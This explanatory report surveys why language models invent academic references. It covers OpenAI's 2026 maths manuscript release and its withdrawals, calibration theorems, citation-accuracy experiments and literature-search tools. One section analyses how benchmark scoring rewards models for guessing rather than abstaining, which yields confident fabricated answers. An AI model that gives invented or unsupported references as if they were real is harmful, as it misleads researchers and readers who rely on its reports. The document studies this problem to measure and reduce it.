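On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on GitHub. They covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Some of the problems were famous, such as whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent.

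OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could have issues, and promised to fix them quickly and keep every earlier version public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Readers can therefore tell which results a computer has checked and which a mathematician still needs to check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside index of part of the release, makes this easier by putting a badge beside each group of papers that has a Lean version. A warning attached to a particular result is more useful than a chatbot's general notice that its answers may be wrong. Developers could label references in the same way, according to whether software had found them in a database.

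OpenAI made the first correction within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts on 7 October. The stated reason was a mathematical sign error, not a problem with references. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file in the repository.

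By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level. If each proof corresponds to one manuscript, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%, were withdrawn or needed repairs because of mistakes found within four days. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be higher, since many of the papers are long and few people can check them.

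The withdrawals also show how an error in one paper can affect others that rely on it. The manuscript on equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other results from the same release. Four manuscripts cite one on the zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. OpenAI could trace the dependent papers and withdraw them together because it had produced all of them and kept them in one place. An ordinary journal publisher has no such power over the papers that cite its articles.

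OpenAI disclosed less than outsiders had asked for. A week before the release, an independent group of mathematicians whom the company had consulted published guidelines for AI developers. They wanted developers to publish the prompts, time and computing used for each result, and to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models. OpenAI gave an average of about three hours of computing per result on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

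OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts but kept the model that produced them private. Readers could examine every reference in the manuscripts, but they could not run the model to see how its references would change with a different prompt, or whether it would give no reference when there was nothing to cite. Galactica is still easier to study in this respect because Meta published its weights.

### Disclosures and withdrawals

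The table sets out the main safeguard that each developer offered and its response once problems emerged.

| Release | Safeguard or warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Warning that answers could be false | Kept the service online |
| Llama, February 2023 | Weights only for approved researchers | Asked websites to remove leaked copies; later opened access with Llama 2 |
| Elsa, June 2025 | Internal documents; staff to verify the output | Acknowledged the problem; said use was voluntary |
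| Prism, January 2026 | Scientists to verify their references | No change reported in the first two days |
| Ten mathematical results, summer 2026 | A Lean proof of each | Reworded the announcement |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Lean proofs of some; warning about the rest | Withdrew three and repaired others |

None of these safeguards involves a published fabrication rate. Galactica's paper came closer, with an appendix that separated invented citations from wrong ones for two of the smaller models. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because a research paper has more room for such results than a product announcement. Today they would most naturally appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and failures. But a system card often covers only the model, and a fabrication rate for GPT-5.2 without search would be weak evidence of Prism's rate.

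No developer is on record as having withdrawn ChatGPT, Llama, Elsa or Prism because of invented references. OpenAI did withdraw three manuscripts and a social media post, but for faults other than invented references. Galactica therefore remains the only one of these tools to have closed amid complaints about references, and the reason it closed is uncertain.

The absence of withdrawals does not show that later tools rarely invented references. The public learned about Elsa's invented studies because employees talked to a reporter, and similar failures at a company whose staff kept quiet would not come to light this way. A developer that hosts its own model can also reduce the problem without announcing that it had one. Outsiders do not know how many tools developers tested, found unreliable and never released. The absence of withdrawals is equally consistent with references improving quickly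 and with users accepting that they had to check them.

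## Why language models invent references

A model writes a reference from likely continuations, but that alone doesn't explain why so many of the references are false. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for some kinds of fact, a calibrated model will produce false statements even when its training text contains no errors.

### Facts that appear only once

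Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts the way they can work out a sum. It applies to base models that are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things occur in the kind of text they learned from. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose the training text consists of ten documents, each stating one person's birthday. Four give Ana's, three give Ben's, and Chen, Dara and Eli have one each. The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents (not the number of people), here 3/10 or 30%.

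1. The once-seen share estimates how often the next document will state a birthday that the first ten lack. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Since 30% of the documents so far contained a fact found nowhere else, about 30% of future documents will probably contain a new one.
2. A calibrated model therefore gives about 30% of its probability to birthdays that its training text lacks. If it gave them none, it would overstate how often documents mention the five birthdays it has learned.
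3. The model has no way to tell which of the missing birthdays are true. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false statements.

For a training text of $n$ documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{once-seen share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

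Ten documents are far too few for the formula, since the last term alone would be about 2.2. With a million documents, that term shrinks to 0.007. The miscalibration term matters more because a model can hallucinate less by being less calibrated. Training after the base stage often makes models less calibrated, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. So the theorem does not show that a finished chatbot must make things up.

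In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

### Why references should be an exception

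Kalai and Vempala did not think their theorem explained invented references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, a university web page and several indexes, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, apart from those of very recent papers. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as another cause, since a model's weights have to store a great deal besides titles.

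Galactica's results support the exception. The smaller model that cited by title invented 8.3% of its answers for papers cited 100 to 499 times, which the theorem does not explain. It invented most often for papers cited once, which might look like the once-seen effect.

The exception holds less reliably for the rest of a reference. A paper's title may appear on a dozen web pages while its page numbers appear on only one or two. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which could leave a single copy of a passage that was originally repeated.

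A later theorem, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), allows for more causes. Any model that writes statements can also be used to sort them, by accepting as valid those to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. The model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the sorter's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, minus small corrections. Anything that makes the sorter confuse true and false statements, such as the model storing facts badly, therefore also produces hallucinations.

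In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor storage may cause models to invent references. They argue that a database of titles compiled from the same training text would be more reliable than the network. This diagnosis is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out the once-seen effect and did not test it on references.

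### Memory and citation counts

If poor storage is the cause, models should do better on papers that their training text mentions often. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using citation counts as a stand-in for the number of mentions. Without access to search, the model suggested five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Niimi looked up all 100 by hand in Google Scholar and found that 15 references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

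For the real papers, Niimi used software to score how closely each generated entry resembled the true one. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher, out of a maximum of 1.

Niimi also identified two thresholds. At around 90 citations, the model seemed to start shifting from assembling an entry out of likely parts to recalling it. The second, 1,248, is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect entries. Niimi goes too far in describing entries above this level as nearly verbatim, since GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and journal for one of the study's own examples, a paper with 12,218 citations.

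Among the 68 partly wrong entries, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose, but co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning a paper's title and first author in many kinds of text but giving the journal and page numbers mainly in reference lists.

The year showed no relationship with citations. Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year when the topic was active, but the prompt may be partly responsible. In it, Niimi asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as the example year, and all four flawed entries that the study prints beside the correct ones are dated 2023.

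The correlation is better evidence about corrupted references than about fabricated ones, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count to compare. It also comes from one model, one field and 100 references. But it fits the pattern in Galactica's results.

### Blended papers and an easy format

Language models with a poor memory of the literature produce complete references instead of leaving gaps, partly because pieces of different papers fit together so well. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 about a marketing technique, the model combined two surnames from one real paper, the opening of another paper's title ("RFM and CLV"), and a journal name close to a real one.

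Blending affects famous papers too. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote two heavily cited papers with similar titles but not that one. Niimi counted the entry as partly wrong, but its title would probably make it fabricated under the *Lancet* definition. He likens the error, only as an analogy, to what happens in a type of memory network when similar stored patterns merge into a new one.

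The format of a reference is much easier to learn than its contents. Every reference in a training text shows where the surname, year and title go, whichever paper it describes. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) lists an invented reference with a preprint number ending in 12345, which appeared in a 2025 conference paper. The number has the right form but looks like a placeholder.

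*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collected 108,000 references from nine models in eight citation styles. The error rate for any given detail, such as the authors or the year, differed by less than four percentage points between styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The models apparently had trouble with the facts rather than the formatting.

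The number of references requested did affect accuracy. One base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family got 57.1% of titles right when the prompt asked for five references but only 32.5% when it asked for fifteen. Across the experiment, the first two references in an answer were the most accurate. Asking for a long list may push the model past the papers it memorized well.

### Asking the model who wrote the paper

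If a model remembers real papers better than ones it invented, its answers to follow-up questions might reveal which are invented. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, adapted the way detectives interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. They had each of six models generate 1,000 titles on 200 computer-science topics, and labelled a title as invented if an exact Bing search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles and agreed with the Bing-based labels on at least 99.

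The researchers then asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who wrote each paper, and had it score how much the three lists of authors overlapped. They also asked it directly, ten times, whether the paper existed. For a randomly chosen pair of one real and one invented title, GPT-4's author answers ranked the real one higher about 88% of the time. The best of three ways of asking directly reached 89%, and combining the methods worked better still. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the author question worked better than the direct one, but neither was effective for the smallest Llama.

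Blended titles caused some of the failures. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test also made the opposite error when a model could produce a real title but not its authors. The test therefore measures how strongly a model associates a title with particular names, which is only a clue to whether the paper exists.

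Agrawal and colleagues call the method only partly reliable and "impractically expensive", and say that a publication index would detect invented references more accurately. The result is more useful as evidence about why models invent references. They argue that if the model has enough information to distinguish many real titles from invented ones, developers may be able to reduce inventions by changing how it generates text, without retraining it.

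Chen and colleagues looked for this information inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by training simple classifiers on its internal activity while it processed each part of a reference. The classifiers detected wrong details well, but one trained on authors did little better than chance on titles or years. Increasing the activity of certain units in the network produced more errors, and suppressing them produced fewer. These experiments suggest that a model has several separate error signals rather than a single one that marks a whole reference as invented.

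### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that the way tests are scored leads models to give answers even when they could detect that those answers are doubtful. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may keep selecting for guessing.

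Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2; the *Nature* version gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure of a reference expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should give it. At 70%, it expects to lose 0.2 points and should abstain. It breaks even at exactly 75%.

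| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions. They added a check similar to Agrawal's, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone without the check, even though it made about three times as many errors.

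Telling the models the scoring rule did not make them abstain often enough. When the stated penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

These results show that ordinary tests reward guessing, but not that such tests cause fabricated references. Galactica's demo ran a base model, and it still invented references. Chen and colleagues found little difference in citation accuracy between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. However, their prompts required a complete entry, so the study could not show whether the instruction-trained version was more likely to abstain. The incentive argument therefore explains why later training fails to remove invented references more convincingly than it explains how they begin.

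The scoring rule also fits references imperfectly. It treats every error alike, so someone has to decide whether a wrong page number should carry the same penalty as an invented paper. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are crude and that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing. Even with search switched on, accuracy in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which they attribute to heavy reliance on memory. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, though its stated knowledge ends in October 2024, before any of them appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch think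 search services had not yet indexed the newest papers as thoroughly as older ones.

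## Experiments that ask models for references

Most estimates of how often models invent references come from experiments in which researchers ask a model for a literature review or a reading list, look up every entry, and count those that match no real work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) traces this research to Walters and Wilder (2023), who had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT each write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines. They checked all 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

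Walters and Wilder found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's. As a result, only about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references were both real and free of substantive errors, compared with 62% of GPT-4's.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots the harder task of finding references for systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers every paper that meets stated criteria, so its reference list can serve as an answer key. They gave the criteria from 11 published reviews of shoulder disorders to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 55 of its 139 references (39.6%), GPT-4 hallucinated 34 of 119 (28.6%), and Bard hallucinated 95 of 104 (91.4%).

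The harder task may explain why GPT-4's rate was higher here than in Walters and Wilder's experiment, but the definition also differs. Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a reference with a real paper's title but the wrong first author and year would count. Only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references were in the human reviews. About 69 others were real papers that the reviewers had not included, a failure that fabrication rates don't measure.

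### Comparisons of many models

By 2026 researchers were testing many models at once and using software to check the references. The widest range of hallucination rates comes from *GhostCite*, in which Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models generate references in 40 research fields without search. Rao and Callison-Burch give the rates as 14% to 95%, depending on the model, so a single figure for "AI" is of little use to a user.

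Naser's audit, from March 2026, is a good place to see how much such rates depend on the lookup. Naser sent identical prompts to ten models from seven developers, asking for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models answered without search and produced 69,557 references. Software then looked for each one in three databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the closest match out of 100:

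$$\text{score} = 60 \times \text{title overlap} + 20 \times \text{author overlap} + 20 \times \text{year match}$$

Title overlap is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. In the main results, Naser counts every reference that scores below 80 as hallucinated. By that measure, hallucination rates range from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

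The rule can misclassify references in both directions. A reference with a perfectly reproduced title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, so it counts as hallucinated. A reference with an invented title that shares six of eight words with a real one scores 45 for the title and another 40 if the authors and year fit the real paper, so its total of 85 makes it a confirmed match.

Most of the error seems to come from counting real references as fabricated, which inflates the published rates. Naser used another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, to check a sample of 225 references. It classified as real 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored lower. Naser nevertheless describes the published rates as conservative estimates.

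Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range across models to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 then replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the worst model. Most of the 17.4% are what Naser calls near misses, which score 50 to 64 and look like garbled versions of real titles. References that score below 50, with little or no resemblance to any indexed work, make up about 4.5% of the total.

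The same 69,557 references thus yield a rate of 42%, 17% or 4.5%, depending on the definition used. The share that is fabricated in the *Lancet* sense, with a title that matches no publication, is probably between 4.5% and 17%.

### Topic, recency and wording

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of the topic. GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews, two on each of three conditions: major depression, which is widely known and heavily studied; binge eating disorder; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. For each condition, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments.

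GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Asking for a more specialised review had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the model fabricated 46% of references in the specialised review and 17% in the overview, but the two types of review did not differ significantly across all three conditions. All 176 references came from only six answers, so one unusually bad answer could have shifted these percentages a lot.

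This experiment also shows how news coverage can inflate a rate. A Tech.co news report apparently about it (Mallett, 2025) ran under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". The fabrication rate exceeds half only if it includes the 64 real references that contained errors, which bring the total to 99 of 176, or 56%. Many of those errors were wrong or invalid DOIs on papers that a reader could still find by title.

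Other experiments also found that models do worse on less-covered subjects. At the strict cut-off in Naser's audit, the rate was 26.6% for AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser also summarises two earlier studies. Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 references from four models and found rates above 80% when the prompt concerned lower-income countries. Buchanan and colleagues found that over 30% of GPT-3.5's references in economics did not exist, and that reliability fell as the prompts became more specialised.

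Some of this gap may come from database coverage, since Mugaanyi and colleagues relied on Crossref, which may lack some regional journals. Linardon and colleagues searched several databases by hand, so missing records are less likely to explain their result. Their result also fits the evidence that models memorize much-cited papers best.

Models fabricate references more often when asked for recent papers than for classics. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and all ten had a higher fabrication rate for the recent ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the reported rates, which are 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for seminal ones. Both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole dataset.

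A user could lower the risk by asking for classics, but would get a narrow reading list. The references that Naser confirmed had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the citations of human authors with those of six models and found that the models favoured older work. They still did so when the comparison covered only papers from before 2024, which all six could have learned about in training.

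Naser also put the same questions to the models without asking for references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that prompts induce the problem. This conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that these models rarely add references to their answers unless asked. The prompt does not explain why the references are false when someone wants them, as scientists do when they use a model to draft a paper.

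Repeating a prompt helps distinguish real references from invented ones. When a title appeared in only one of three runs of the same prompt, Naser's software matched it to a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that appeared at least twice. Agreement between models was a stronger sign. Titles that only one model produced matched 16.5% of the time, and those from three or more models matched 95.6% of the time. Invented details vary between answers, as in the separate interviews that Agrawal and colleagues tried. But keeping only the repeated titles would also discard real papers that the models have memorized only weakly, which are often the ones a specialist is looking for.

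### Newer and larger models

Newer models usually fabricate fewer references, though Naser found an exception. The fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini at the strict cut-off, and from 16.7% to 9.3% at the looser one. It rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5 at the strict cut-off, and from 19.2% to 22.8% at the looser one. A developer that moves a product to a newer model cannot assume that its references will improve.

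GPT-5-mini also gave fewer references than GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts (3,555 versus 7,824). This may explain part of its lower fabrication rate, since Chen and colleagues found that the first references in an answer are the most accurate. Even so, a shorter list with fewer fabricated references is better for most users.

The larger model did better in both comparisons that Naser could make within a generation. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano, whose rate was 23.3%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did better than Scout (33.5% against 49.4%). Releasing the weights made almost no difference. The five open models averaged 41.3% and the five closed ones 42.3%, although the closed group contained both the best and the worst model. For references, the choice between open and closed release therefore affects who can repair a faulty model much more than how faulty the model is.

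### Switching search on

Chatbots that can search vary in how accurately they cite. Aljamaan and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts and scored the results, with higher scores meaning more errors. Bard produced no references. Elicit and SciSpace, which search the scientific literature, both scored 1, and the search chatbot Perplexity scored 7. Microsoft's Bing scored 11, the same as ChatGPT 3.5, even though it could search the web. Together, the five tools that gave references hallucinated 169 of 500 titles (33.8%).

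Rao and Callison-Burch objected that most earlier experiments had tested models without search, which researchers now normally use. In spring 2026, they tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with each company's search tool. They asked the models for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a format scientists use to store references, and gave only the title and one or two authors' names, as a colleague might.

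The 931 papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and were split into popular, little-cited and recent groups. Depending on the field, typical citation counts ranged from 500 to 3,567 for the popular papers and from 0 to 7 for the little-cited ones. The recent papers dated from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. This is evidence that search does not make up for gaps in memory, because accuracy would be similar in all three groups if it did.

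Some references had a single wrong detail, such as a page number. In others, the title, authors and journal were all wrong because the model had described a different paper. These errors are worse for the reader, because the details may all be consistent and lead to a real work that the author never meant to cite.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tried to correct the entries using their program clibib, which fetches the publisher's own record for a paper without involving a model. When the models used these records to revise their first attempts, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and corrected in a single step.

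The gain may be somewhat larger than it would be in practice, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to help build their answer key, though they cross-checked the key against other databases. The difference between 0.8% and 4.8% is still useful to developers, because it comes from the order of the steps and doesn't require a better model.

The table brings the results together. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the definitions differ as described above.

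| Experiment | Request | Models | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | Short reviews on 42 topics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without search | 636 references in total | 55% and 18% fabricated |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024 | Papers that meet the criteria of 11 reviews | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard | 139, 119 and 104 references | 39.6%, 28.6% and 91.4% hallucinated |
| Aljamaan and colleagues, 2024 | Ten references for each of ten medical prompts | Five chatbots, some with search | 500 references | 33.8% with a hallucinated title |
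| Linardon and colleagues, 2025 | Six reviews on three mental disorders | GPT-4o | 176 references | 19.9% fabricated |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | References in 40 fields | 13 models, without search | Each model's references | 14% to 95% hallucinated |
| Naser, 2026, strict cut-off | References in four fields | Ten models, without search | 69,557 references | 41.7% unconfirmed |
| Naser, 2026, looser cut-off | The same | The same | The same | 17.4% unconfirmed |
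| Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026 | Entries for 931 named papers | Three models, with search | 2,793 entries | 49.1% with at least one wrong or missing detail |

### The models of late 2026

None of the models in the table is among the strongest now available. On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) published on 2 November.

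Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained on 30 September. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, including the finding that models fabricate citations, and another 34% as weakened. When they sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated references, though some other models still made them up. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets its results as showing the best models "at or approaching zero".

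This is the best evidence so far that the problem is shrinking, because the prompts stayed the same while the models changed. But Queen and Zou call an effect "expired" when a fifth or less of the original remains. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding could expire while a typical new model still fabricated one reference in ten. They also note that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models. People who use a free or built-in assistant often get a small model, and small models did worse in Naser's audit.

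The topic of the prompt also matters. Walters and Wilder asked for short reviews on a broad range of topics, and Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o did well on a familiar topic and badly on less familiar ones. Queen and Zou's other results support this, since they class hallucination in niche domains as weakened, not expired. Rerunning the body dysmorphic disorder prompts on late-2026 models would be a harder test of the headline result.

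Conflicting evidence comes from *Zero hallucinated citations*, in which Koellinger and Ugot promote their company's product, SciWeave. They ran 100 questions from ScholarQABench, a test that requires long scientific answers with citations. They report that GPT-5.2 hallucinated 59% of the papers it cited, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 62%, and SciWeave hallucinated none.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are older than the two models that Queen and Zou single out, so both results could be true. But 59% is about five times what Naser found for GPT-5-mini, even at the strict cut-off. This gap between related models suggests that the researchers counted different things or gave the models very different requests. Koellinger and Ugot have put their scripts on GitHub, so an independent group could settle the matter by checking a sample of the flagged references by hand.

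Based on one rerun, the *Weekend reads* headline therefore holds for the strongest models on broad requests. It doesn't yet hold for small models or obscure topics. The headline also covers only invented papers. Models can stop inventing papers and still get the details of real ones wrong, as the models with search did in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment.

### From test prompts to manuscripts

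These experiments record every reference a model supplies, including those that users might discard. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of published papers, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the resulting fabrication rates a likely upper bound on the rate in practice, because researchers test the model in isolation. If a model fabricates 10 of every 100 references and its users catch eight of them, two fabricated references remain.

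It is uncertain how many users check references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% pasted BibTeX entries without checking them. Tay also notes that dedicated search tools almost never invent references, so the risk of not checking depends heavily on the entry's source.

The upper bound may not hold for every kind of request, either. Experimenters usually ask for literature on a topic, and any suitable paper will do. But an author may ask for a source to support a sentence they have already written, and that source may not exist. Galactica's demo had the same problem when it had to supply references for its own claims. None of the experiments in the table measured how often a model abstains when asked to support an existing sentence, although people commonly use writing assistants this way.

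Low match rates can also mislead readers. In *Citing Less Critically*, between 39.5% and 81.9% of the models' citations matched a record in Dimensions, a large bibliographic database. Reporting the rest as fabricated would overstate the number of fabrications, because such databases are incomplete.

Publication is also slow compared with the release of new models. *Citing Less Critically* appeared in September 2026 and tested GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, among others. Turner gives the example of a *PLOS One* study of student assessment that used answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The journal received the study in December 2025 and published it in April 2026.

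*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 256 cases (2.9%), the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out. A third of the 172 papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after its retirement. Once a hosted model is gone, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement or find out whether a surprising rate came from the model or from the lookup. The prompts can still be reused, which is why Queen and Zou could repeat Walters and Wilder's 2023 experiment on later models.

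## Tests of AI tools that search the literature

Many AI tools now search for papers before they answer, and some developers present this as the solution to fabricated references. In tests, searching largely prevents the tools from citing papers that don't exist, but it does much less to prevent them from citing papers that don't support their claims.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a hospital manager asks a tool whether coffee prevents medication errors on night shifts. The literature includes a hypothetical 2017 paper by Marsh and Oyelaran, who measured only nurses' reaction times. A typical tool answers in six steps and can make an error at each one.

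1. The model writes a search query. If it skips the search, it answers from memory and may invent a reference.
2. Software looks for matches in an index by comparing words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The papers it finds nearly always exist, but the index may give the wrong year for one and lack another entirely.
3. A ranking program orders the results and keeps the best few. It may prefer a review that mentions Marsh and Oyelaran's finding to the paper that reported it.
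4. The software adds the selected passages to the text that the model continues. If these are only abstracts, the model never receives the details of the methods.
5. The model writes the answer. If it turns faster reactions into fewer medication errors, a citation of Marsh and Oyelaran for that sentence is unsupported.
6. The tool attaches the references. A model that writes out each reference itself can corrupt or invent one even after a successful search. It is safer for the model to write only a number, which the software replaces with the stored record, but the model can still choose the wrong paper's number.

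### OpenScholar

OpenScholar is a well-documented literature search tool from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), who put a demo online in 2024 and published the system in *Nature* in February 2026. *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) describes the first version. Its database held more than 45 million open-access papers, with embeddings for about 250 million passages. The team trained search and ranking programs for this collection and a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model writes a draft, comments on the draft's weaknesses, searches for more papers to fill the gaps, and revises. This process can add missing sources, but the model may overlook its own mistakes.

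The team built ScholarQABench, a test set of about 3,000 questions from experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), GPT-4o without retrieval fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations. That is far above the 19.9% that Linardon and colleagues found for the same model in mental health reviews. Harder questions may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in how fabrication was defined. In the 2024 account, Asai gave a similar range, 80% to 95%, for citations that were "inaccurate or nonexistent", which would include corrupted references.

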